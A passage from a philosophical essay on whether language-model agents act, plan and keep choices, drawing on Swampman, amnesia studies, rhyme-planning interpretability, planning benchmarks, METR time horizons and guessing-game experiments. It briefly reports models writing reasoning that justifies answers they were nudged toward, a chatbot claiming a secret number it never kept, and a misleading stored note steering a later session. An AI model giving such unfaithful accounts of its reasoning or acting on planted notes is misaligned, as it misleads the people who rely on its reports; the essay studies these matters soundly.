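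According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin regards a basic chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case that depends on whether its in-context learning is systematic enough. An occasional lucky improvement wouldn't count. Butlin accepts the Smallville characters as agents, and sees an even clearer case in Reflexion, where a language model evaluates its own attempts to improve later ones. Neither system needs to change its weights to learn from what it has done. Butlin's criterion is whether a system reliably changes what it does in response to information about what works.

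### Which history each argument supports

| Argument | Training | Present session | Earlier sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Räz | counts, though perhaps not if the system can no longer change | counts if the system learns from results | not required |
| Dretske | counts | may count | not required |
| Butlin | counts if it rewards success over several steps | counts if learning is systematic | not required |
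| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | doesn't count if every copy shares it | unclear | count if the system can draw on them |

Fischer and Ravizza's argument is hard to place in the table because it concerns responsibility. It suggests that a system's origins matter, but it gives no special role to earlier sessions, since people can own a skill without remembering how they acquired it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore give premise (1) its best support, but even they accept characters whose whole past lies within one simulation. A defender of the premise could make the weaker claim that an agent must have learned in the right way at some point. The other arguments support that claim much better, but together with premise (2) it doesn't show that current systems aren't agents. A coding model that practised thousands of repairs in training has learned from its own attempts, even if it has no record of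 the repair it made yesterday.

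## Agents without a past and agents without memory

If an agent must have learned in the right way at some point, a being that has never learned anything can't act, however capable it seems. Donald Davidson imagined such a being in his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

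People with profound amnesia have a past but can't recall it, which makes them the reverse of Swampman. A language model at the start of a session is more like them than like Swampman, because it also has a past, the training that shaped its weights.

### Swampman

Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and it can't remember the house. Davidson also doubted that it means anything by the sounds it makes or has any thoughts. In his view, words and thoughts get their content from causal contact with things. If only seeing the moon prompts someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". Swampman has had no such contact. The standard account of action requires beliefs and desires, so if Swampman has no thoughts, it doesn't act when it opens the front door.

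Davidson adds in a footnote that an accidental or artificial object could still think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history, though Davidson doesn't say how long that would take. If an afternoon of interacting with people and objects is enough, then the history that thought requires can be short, and a session might contain some of it.

Many philosophers find this verdict hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues about teleosemantics, the theory that mental states get their content from what evolution or learning shaped them to do. Swampman was their main reason for not adopting it, because they found it wildly implausible that he has no contentful mental states. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers who share this reaction "Swampman intuitionists".

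Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, separates whether a chance duplicate would have the same thoughts as the original from whether it would have any thoughts at all. Swampman can't remember a house it has never seen, because remembering requires having been there, but it may still be able to think about the door in front of it. If the handle sticks, Swampman will push harder. Anyone who grants that it has a thought about the handle has little reason to deny that it opened the door.

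A model trained only on text is an awkward case for Davidson. He allows that people can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but holds that thought and language must at some point rest on direct contact with things. The model's only contact with the moon is through people who saw it and wrote about it. By Davidson's standard, a coding agent is probably better placed to mean something by "the test failed" than by "the parcel came late", because it runs tests and has no direct contact with parcels.

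### The screening-off argument

Swampman behaves as Davidson would have because it starts from the same physical state. In symbols,

$$P(B\mid S,I,H)=P(B\mid S,I)$$

where $B$ is what a system does from now on, $S$ is its complete present state, $I$ is everything that reaches it from outside from now on, and $H$ is its past. Once we know $S$ and $I$, learning about $H$ doesn't improve our predictions. Statisticians say that the present state screens off the past. This suggests an argument against any historical requirement on agency:

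1. Two systems in the same complete present state will behave alike in the same surroundings, whatever their pasts.
2. So a system's past affects its behaviour only by helping to produce its present state.
3. So if the past matters to agency in any other way, it matters only to what we should call the behaviour.

The first premise is easy to check with language models, because a model computes the same scores from a forged record of eighteen tool calls as from an identical real one. In the real session, the agent made its nineteenth call after rejecting its own earlier diagnosis, but an agent given the forged record would have made no earlier diagnosis to reject.

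Defenders of a historical requirement can accept all three steps and reply that the dispute is about what to call the behaviour. Davidson gives them an analogy. Two patches of skin can be physically identical even though only one is sunburned, because only one was burned by the sun. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, even though it depends on what caused it. In the same way, two tool calls could be physically identical even though only one is an action.

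The sunburn analogy works well for descriptions that mention the past, such as "gave up its diagnosis" or "kept its promise". "Acted" is less clearly a description of this kind. Both patches of skin are burned and need the same treatment, whatever caused the burn. So the historical theorist still has to show that acting is like being sunburned rather than just being burned. Dretske and Räz try to do this by tying action to reasons or control that only learning can provide. Without such an argument, the example shows only that a historical requirement is coherent. The example also leaves the requirement with little practical use while a session is running, because the real and the forged session would respond to a warning or a failed test in the same way.

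### Agency and rationality in the present

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening. He objected to theories that pick out actions by their earlier causes. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them in the same pattern with strings. A driver coasting downhill can be guiding the car without touching anything, as long as they are ready to step in. By this standard, Swampman acts when he opens the door. The repair agent plausibly acted too, since it was ready to change course and did so when the tests failed.

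Frankfurt took a similar view of ownership. People own a desire if they identify with it, which roughly means they want it to be the desire that moves them. An unwilling addict takes a drug because of a craving they would rather not act on, while a willing addict endorses the craving. Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how a person came to have these attitudes. Fischer and Ravizza disagree. A common objection is that a neuroscientist could implant a complete set of desires and endorsements overnight. Frankfurt accepted that someone with an implanted character could still be responsible for what they did.

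This supports the case for Swampman's agency more than the case for a language model's. Swampman has a copy of Davidson's whole mental structure, or at least of its physical basis, but it is unclear whether a model has desires, let alone attitudes about which desires should move it. Someone who follows Frankfurt could therefore deny that the repair was the agent's own without mentioning the agent's history.

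In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends the related view that your past, including your earlier beliefs, affects what you ought to believe now only through its effect on your present mental state. He imagines a machine that scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from the evidence she has, without settling whether either is the traveller.

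For this reason, Hedden rejects a standard rule called conditionalization:

$$P_1(D)=P_0(D\mid E)$$

The rule requires that, once you learn $E$, your new confidence in $D$ equals your earlier confidence in $D$ on the assumption that $E$ was true. Applying it to the duplicate in Los Angeles requires first deciding whether the traveller's earlier beliefs were the duplicate's own. Hedden replaces it with a rule about what your present evidence supports.

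Hedden's rule fits the repair agent well. At the nineteenth call, the agent's confidence that the date function is at fault should depend on the test results in its context, and another model with the same context should be equally confident. If the harness has replaced the earlier steps with a summary, the agent can't compare its current confidence with its confidence at the fifth call, but it can still judge what the remaining evidence supports.

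Choices are harder for Hedden's approach to handle than beliefs. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Hedden can say that Frank goes wrong because the same evidence can't support all of those beliefs. But a coding agent that keeps switching between two equally good patches never finishes, though each step looks reasonable by itself. Hedden, who extends the approach beyond belief in *Reasons without Persons*, could answer that a half-written patch gives the agent a present reason to continue with it. That answer doesn't cover a plan that hasn't changed any files yet. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one rule that applies across time, which is to fill in the details of the plans one has already partly made.

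### Why action takes time

Christine Korsgaard argues that nobody can act as a momentary self. In a 1989 reply to Derek Parfit, who thought that personal identity over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, Korsgaard pointed out that even a trivial choice takes you some way into the future. Someone who puts bread in the oven is relying on being the one who takes it out. In later work, Korsgaard adds that a person who would abandon an aim at the first contrary impulse never really willed it. The apparent decision would be one impulse in a series, with no agent directing them.

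Bratman reaches a similar conclusion by considering plans, which link the person who forms an intention to the person who later carries it out. These links help make a human a single agent over months and years.

If Korsgaard is right, a single forward pass is too brief to be an action, because it can't carry anything out. But an agent only has to last as long as its action, and the repair took forty tool calls. Neither Korsgaard's argument nor Bratman's requires the agent to have a past before the decision. Swampman could decide in the swamp to walk into town and then do so, provided it can have intentions at all.

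A longer past might also matter if agents had to understand what they do as part of a life story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson denies that they must. He calls some people, including himself, Episodic, meaning that they have little or no sense that the self they are now was there in the more distant past or will be there in the more distant future. They know facts about their past but don't experience their lives as a story, and they obviously act. Strawson adds that the past can affect what someone does without being remembered, much as a musician's practice affects a performance. But this example also supports Räz and Dretske, since the musician did have to practise.

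### Decisions without remembered experience

Strawson's Episodic people can still recall what they did yesterday, but the man known as K.C. could not. A motorcycle accident in 1981 damaged several areas of his brain, including the hippocampus, which is involved in forming memories. Afterwards he couldn't recall a single experience from any period of his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, K.C. said he didn't know and described his state of mind as blank. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence against describing people like him as trapped in the present, as scientists and writers often have.

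Some of it comes from a study of K.C. that Kwan and colleagues published in 2012. They used a task in which people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait, and a simple formula describes this fairly well:

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

Here $V$ is the immediate sum that a person values as much as receiving the amount $A$ after a delay $D$, and $k$ measures how quickly the value falls as the delay grows. If $k$ is 0.25 per year, $100 in one year is worth $80 now, and $100 in ten years is worth about $29. Someone who could consider only the present should have a very high $k$, while someone with no grasp of time might have a $k$ of zero and always take the larger sum. K.C.'s results for $100 and for $2,000, over delays of up to ten years, fit neither pattern and were well within the range of about 18 people without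 amnesia.

Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, gave the task to K.C. and five other people with amnesia, and to 20 controls. For each sum, participants made six choices at each of seven delays, from one week to ten years. After every choice, the computer adjusted the immediate sum to find the point at which the two options were equally attractive. Kwan also counted how many details the patients gave when they described past events or imagined future ones, and compared them with a separate group of controls. The table gives their percentile ranks, where the 50th is average:

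| Measure | K.C. | All six patients |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in remembered events | below 1st | below 1st to 4th |
| Detail in imagined future events | below 1st | below 1st to 19th |
| Value placed on a later $100 | 50th | 25th to 81st |
| Value placed on a later $2,000 | 63rd | 27th to 77th |

The patients also showed normal caution when they chose between a certain sum and a gamble. One of them, D.A., said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his former profession. K.C. and three others said they had followed a gut feeling.

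All of this money was hypothetical, which may have made the task easier. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested seven people with amnesia and 16 controls on two tasks. One used hypothetical money, and the patients again chose normally. In the other, participants could immediately see a photograph partly covered by black lines, or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it. At longer delays, the patients chose to wait more often than the controls did. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money using values they already have, but must judge whether a photograph is worth waiting for from the waits and pictures they have just experienced.

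A gambling task supports the same conclusion. Players draw cards from several decks and have to learn from their wins and losses which decks pay off in the long run. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the better decks, even with no pause between draws. They didn't favour the risky decks either. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues likewise found no sign of recklessness in one person with episodic amnesia. So these patients seem to apply values they formed long ago fairly well, but struggle to form new ones from recent results.

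Researchers also dispute whether a forgotten choice can still influence a person. People who choose between two things they like about equally tend to rate the chosen one more highly afterwards. In 2001, Lieberman and colleagues reported that patients with amnesia did this even for choices they had forgotten. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* attributes that result to a statistical artefact and argues that the change occurs only for choices people remember. If so, some human choices leave no lasting preference once people forget them.

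### What amnesia leaves intact

K.C. kept most of the general knowledge he had before the accident, including facts about his own life. He knew which school events came before others, that he had visited New Orleans and that his brother had died. He understood that nobody can undo the past. When an interviewer for Craver and colleagues asked how he could change the future, he answered, "By doing different things." He also knew that people who regret something might try to make it right, although he couldn't think of any regrets of his own.

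His character was stable after the accident, but it had changed. He had been something of a daredevil, and now he was calm and quiet. When asked to describe himself, he described the man he had become, so he must have learned something about himself since the accident, even though he couldn't recall learning it. Skills can build up in the same way. In the 1960s, Brenda Milner reported that H.M., another man with profound amnesia, got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before.

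K.C. surely acted. If he made a cup of tea and had no memory of it an hour later, he still made the tea. Forgetting an action doesn't change whether it happened, and neither does the end of a session. If the repair agent was acting when it turned to the time-zone code, the later loss of its record can't change that, just as a programmer who repaired the scheduler and died that evening would still have repaired it. The second half of premise (2), that current systems carry nothing forward from a session, is therefore irrelevant to whether they acted during it. What they had when the session began could matter.

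### Where the comparison with a model fails

| | K.C. | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | mostly kept from before the accident | in the weights |
| Character | stable, and he can describe it | tendencies from training and instructions |
| The task in hand | easily lost once his attention moves on | in the context, in whole or in summary |
| Earlier tasks | no recollection, but possible traces in habit or skill | no trace unless something stores one |
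| Between tasks | his life goes on | the session has closed |

During a task, the repair agent has the better memory. It can reread the exact output of its failed test, whereas K.C. might forget that he had run one. Its context also contains the kind of recent results that the patients in the gambling and photograph tasks found hard to use, although a model may not use them well.

Once the task is over, K.C. is better off than the agent, because his brain continues to change with what he does while the agent's weights stay the same. He also formed his knowledge and values over about thirty years of making choices and living with the results, as one person with one body. The model learned largely from other people's writing, and many sessions can start from the same weights at the same time.

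Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento* (2000), is closer to a model that can store notes. He can't form new memories, and he hunts his wife's killer using photographs, notes and tattoos. An acquaintance, Teddy, tells Leonard that he has already killed the man. Leonard burns the evidence and writes down Teddy's number plate as a clue, knowing that he will forget doing so and go after Teddy. He later kills Teddy because of the note. Leonard has carried out his own earlier choice without remembering it, but the reason he would give for the killing is false. A model that reads a misleading note at the start of a session could be in a similar position, except that anyone might have written the note.

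Defenders of premise (1) can accept K.C. as an agent, because the premise requires a record or trace of past choices and he has plenty of traces. His case counts against a stricter version, on which an agent must be able to recall what it did before. Without that version, defenders can't deny that the model is an agent just because a new session has no record of earlier ones. They would have to argue that the traces training left in its weights are not its own.

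## Planning within a session

The repair agent wrote a four-step plan before it changed any code. Experiments can help show whether a system like this is planning or only producing text that looks like a plan. For this purpose, a system counts as planning if it represents a later outcome, chooses its current steps because of that outcome, and revises them when conditions change.

A model can behave predictably without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. An observer could predict its later outputs from its present state, but the model doesn't choose any number in order to reach a later one.

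Planning could happen in a model's internal activity, before the model has written anything about the outcome. It could also happen in text, when the model works out a plan in writing and then follows it. Or the harness could supply a plan that its programmers worked out. Evidence of planning in one of these places doesn't show that it happens in the others.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by having it finish rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have picked a rhyme first and written toward it.

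A model's internal activity is hard to read directly, because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model using 30 million simpler units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". The tracing explained only the imitation, so they turned features up or down in the model itself to see how its text changed.

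Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model often ended the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end with "green" by adding a feature from another poem, but only if they added it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also raised the probability of a comparison using "like" in the middle of the line.

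In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with a word the researchers had added, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The couplet no longer rhymes, but the second line makes sense and leads up to its last word.

This is good evidence that the model represented a later word and chose earlier words because of it. It doesn't show how often the model does this unprompted, because the 70% figure measures how often the model used a word the researchers added. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the others or their tool missed the plan. Their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also took as given how the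 model moves information between tokens, which is how a planned rhyme would reach the end of the line.

### Tests on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have studied models with public weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token. Steering one model toward "-ight" changed its line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

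They also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests the rest of the line had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion weights.

A simpler explanation is that a model looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its attempts. The other models relied on the last word of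 the first line throughout and hardly used the information at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found mixed evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 family. They tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this reliably. Turning off the features for the coming word made the correct article less likely, so these features helped choose it. In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The models mostly retrieved the right sound from the earlier text when they were near the end of the second line.

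*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in two smaller models, an intervention changed the rhyme only when applied at the last token before the rhyming word. The same intervention at the line break had no effect. That looks more like choosing the next word than planning a line.

These results count against the claim that all language models plan their rhymes, but not against the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because most of these models are small and signs of planning generally increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, since the model always continues from the correct text. If it fails to prepare for "accountant", the text still supplies "an" before it has to predict the next word. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue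 from its own bad choices. Coding models often have such training, but none of these experiments tested a coding agent at work.

One forward pass can also do only a limited amount of work. Maar and colleagues discuss an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that takes the same time over every token can't be reasoning in a principled way by itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could solve a long puzzle in a single pass, but picking a rhyme takes much less work. A model that writes out its reasoning can also use more passes on a harder problem.

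### Formal planning problems

Researchers test planning with puzzles that have checkable solutions. Each puzzle specifies a starting state, a goal and the available actions, along with what each action requires and changes. For example, a truck in Paris may have to deliver a package to London. A valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

PlanBench, an older benchmark, helped give language models a reputation for being unable to plan. Early models did badly on its block-stacking tasks, even though these use at most five blocks and have solutions of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new, much harder tasks of eight types. Some involve up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers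 also ran conventional planning programs, which search for a solution, for up to 30 minutes per task.

To find out whether the models relied on familiar wording, they made a disguised version of every task by replacing all the names with random strings. "Drive" no longer meant anything, but the action still had the same requirements and effects. The table gives the number of tasks solved, including results for a model from 2026 that they added later:

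| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the puzzles disguised, DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 41%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only about 6%. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types anyway, for example by noticing that a grid with things to push must be the game Sokoban. If it had been relying on memories of those puzzles, its score should have fallen more on the four types it never recognised, but it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. Wording still affects how well these models plan, but the best one can plan mostly without relying on it.

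Gemini solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, a type of puzzle that involves repetitive actions, but only 15 of the 45 in Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the Sokoban tasks. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from there. This method can produce very long plans without requiring the model to look far ahead, so the length of a plan is a poor measure of how much planning it took.

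Corrêa and colleagues tested whether models can find a plan, but not whether they can carry one out. Nothing unexpected happens during the tests, so the results can't show whether a model would revise its plan if conditions changed.

### Whether written plans guide later steps

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and explain how it got 95, it described the method people learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Internally, the model had used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to determine that it ended in 5, then combined the two results.

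That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have caused it. Reasoning written before an answer could cause it, but doesn't always. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged toward wrong answers often wrote reasoning that justified them. Chen and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer reasoning models in 2025. Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of planning, because the model seems to have the answer first and then write toward it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote toward "rabbit". In such cases, the model's plan differs from the reasoning it writes.

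The repair agent could have written its plan as a justification of this kind, to support an early guess that the date function was at fault. But the plan then stayed in the context, where it could affect every later step. A plan can guide what a model does even if it is not an accurate account of why the model chose it.

The formal planning tests offer some indirect evidence that written reasoning helps models plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better than GPT-4.1 probably because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. Neither finding shows that a particular written step caused a particular move. A more direct test would be to edit the plan, for instance by naming a different function as the suspect, and see whether the agent's next tool calls change. If they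 stayed the same, the original plan probably wasn't guiding them.

### What the harness contributes

A harness can do part of the planning as well. If it puts every task through the same stages, such as writing a test, changing the code and reviewing the result, its programmers chose those stages in advance. A harness could also give the model access to a planning program like Scorpion Maidu, in which case the model would describe the problem and the goal, and the program would find the steps.

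In the repair example, the harness ran the tools and kept the plan in the context. The model supplied the content of the plan, since nothing in the harness mentioned date functions or time zones. Without the harness, the same model might have failed, because it would have had no test results to base its plan on.

### METR's time horizons

Most evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. The measure refers to the human's time, and the model may finish much faster. In a simple version of the calculation,

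$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model completes half of the 27-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks of under seven hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of these tasks involve software. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

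The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had relatively few very long tasks, and it had often estimated rather than measured how long they take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

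Even an exact time horizon wouldn't measure planning. A task can take a person days because it involves a lot of reading or many similar edits, while a Sokoban puzzle that takes minutes may require looking many moves ahead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

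Results also depend on the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and part of the difference may come from having to decide what the goal is.

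A long horizon is still some evidence of planning. An agent can't easily finish a day's worth of connected programming if its early choices ignore what it will need later. But success also depends on knowledge, recovering from errors and avoiding goal drift, and the horizon combines all of these in one number.

### Whether this is enough for agency

Planning of this kind seems to be enough for agency on accounts that define agency as the pursuit of goals. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. When a puzzle is disguised and the model doesn't recognise its type, the model can work out what an action does only from the stated requirements and effects. A model that still finds a valid plan is very likely choosing actions for their effects. A stricter test would keep the name "drive" but change what driving does. Dung's planning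 dimension requires decisions that depend on one another over time, and valid plans of several hundred steps contain many such decisions.

Bratman's planning theory also requires that a plan settle a question and resist being reopened. The rhyme experiment doesn't show this, because features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model may have been considering both candidates without settling on either. The formal puzzles don't show it either, since the model never has to act on its plan when something else looks more attractive.

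The short horizon is a weaker objection, since Bratman's theory allows intentions to cover very short periods. A longer horizon more plausibly makes a difference of degree. If an hour were too short for planning agency and 27 hours were long enough, AI systems would have become planning agents at some point between March 2025 and November 2026 just by getting better at software tasks.

An agent can plan for outcomes after its session ends, even though it won't be there to carry out the plan, so the end of the session doesn't seem to be a better place to draw the line. Before it finishes, the repair agent could add a comment warning whoever next edits the scheduler about the time-zone conversion. People do something similar when they write a will, which somebody else has to carry out.

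## Whether a model keeps to its choices within a session

The repair agent could reread its plan at every step. A guessing game tests whether a model keeps to a choice it has not written down.

### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot told to think of an object makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object. In their test, the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then has the software regenerate the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers.

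Suppose a model is playing a guessing game in which the object could be a lemon, a banana, a tennis ball or a brick. It has said that the object is edible, which leaves the lemon and the banana. When the player gives up, the network assigns "lemon" a probability of 0.6 and "banana" 0.4. If this step were rerun ten times, the model would answer "lemon" about six times and "banana" about four, whereas a person who had picked the lemon would say "lemon" every time. If the player instead asks whether the object is sour, the decoder may draw "yes", which leaves only the lemon, but a person would answer based on the object they had already picked.

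The test can miss the problem, because a decoder that always takes the most probable token would say "lemon" on every rerun. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a more general argument. Suppose a model reads an instruction to choose secretly and replies only "DONE". Every run with that text has the same internal state, so one run can't have chosen the lemon while another chose the banana.

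I think this rules out less than it seems to, because someone who always picks seven is still making a choice. If a model's state after "DONE" already favoured seven, and all its later answers fitted seven, we could reasonably call seven its choice, even though every run would make the same one. But in experiments, most models don't meet even these two conditions.

### Tests of unwritten choices

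Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. A system that picks a number before hearing the question, and answers honestly, should satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid \text{“Is it } i\text{?”})=1$$

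Seven of the models scored 0, which means they answered no for every number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which looks about right. But when it had only three numbers to choose from, it scored 2.18, so it typically answered yes to about two of the three.

Huang and colleagues also asked two models up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5% of them. The researchers attribute this to the models' lack of a lasting choice of object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the prompt named the object and listed the correct rankings by properties such as weight and size. The lack of a lasting choice can therefore explain only some of the contradictions.

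In a harder task based on a magic trick, models had to think of four numbers, then duplicate, move and discard them as instructed. If a model follows the steps correctly, the last number left always matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model got a match in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, got a match every time.

Huang and colleagues call this a bypass because the reasoning text gives the model somewhere to write the numbers. The result also doesn't show that the model kept a choice over several turns, because the experimenters supplied its earlier replies. The model could have picked all four numbers at the end and then worked through the moves.

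### Hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning can preserve a choice if the model writes it there and the software keeps the text. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports that many services discard this text after each turn, although newer Claude models keep it by default.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, measured the difference this makes. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. They ran the same test on a game in which the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. The table gives the range of pass rates for four open-weight models:

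| What the model could read | Hangman | Patient game |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a private note it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

In the patient game, the low scores with private text came from one model, Qwen3-32B, so having somewhere to write down a choice isn't always enough for a model to keep to it.

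Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model that reads only the visible conversation can't both leave more than one word possible as its secret and answer consistently with a fixed secret. When two words fit the conversation so far and a guess calls for a different reply depending on which one is the secret, the model has the same information in both cases, so it can't be sure of replying correctly in both. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that always chose "jazz" after a certain opening could work that out again on every turn and never contradict itself. The proof therefore rules out only a secret that varies between runs and leaves no trace in the text.

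On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to pick a five-digit number and score their guesses. It said each time that it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself in every game by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When they guessed that number, it answered that only two digits were right.

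Their simulations also show that a player can be consistent without having settled on a number. One simulated player drew a number at the start, while another drew a new one before each answer from those that still fitted its earlier answers. Guessers needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either player, so nobody could tell from the results which one had a secret number.

### Internal activity

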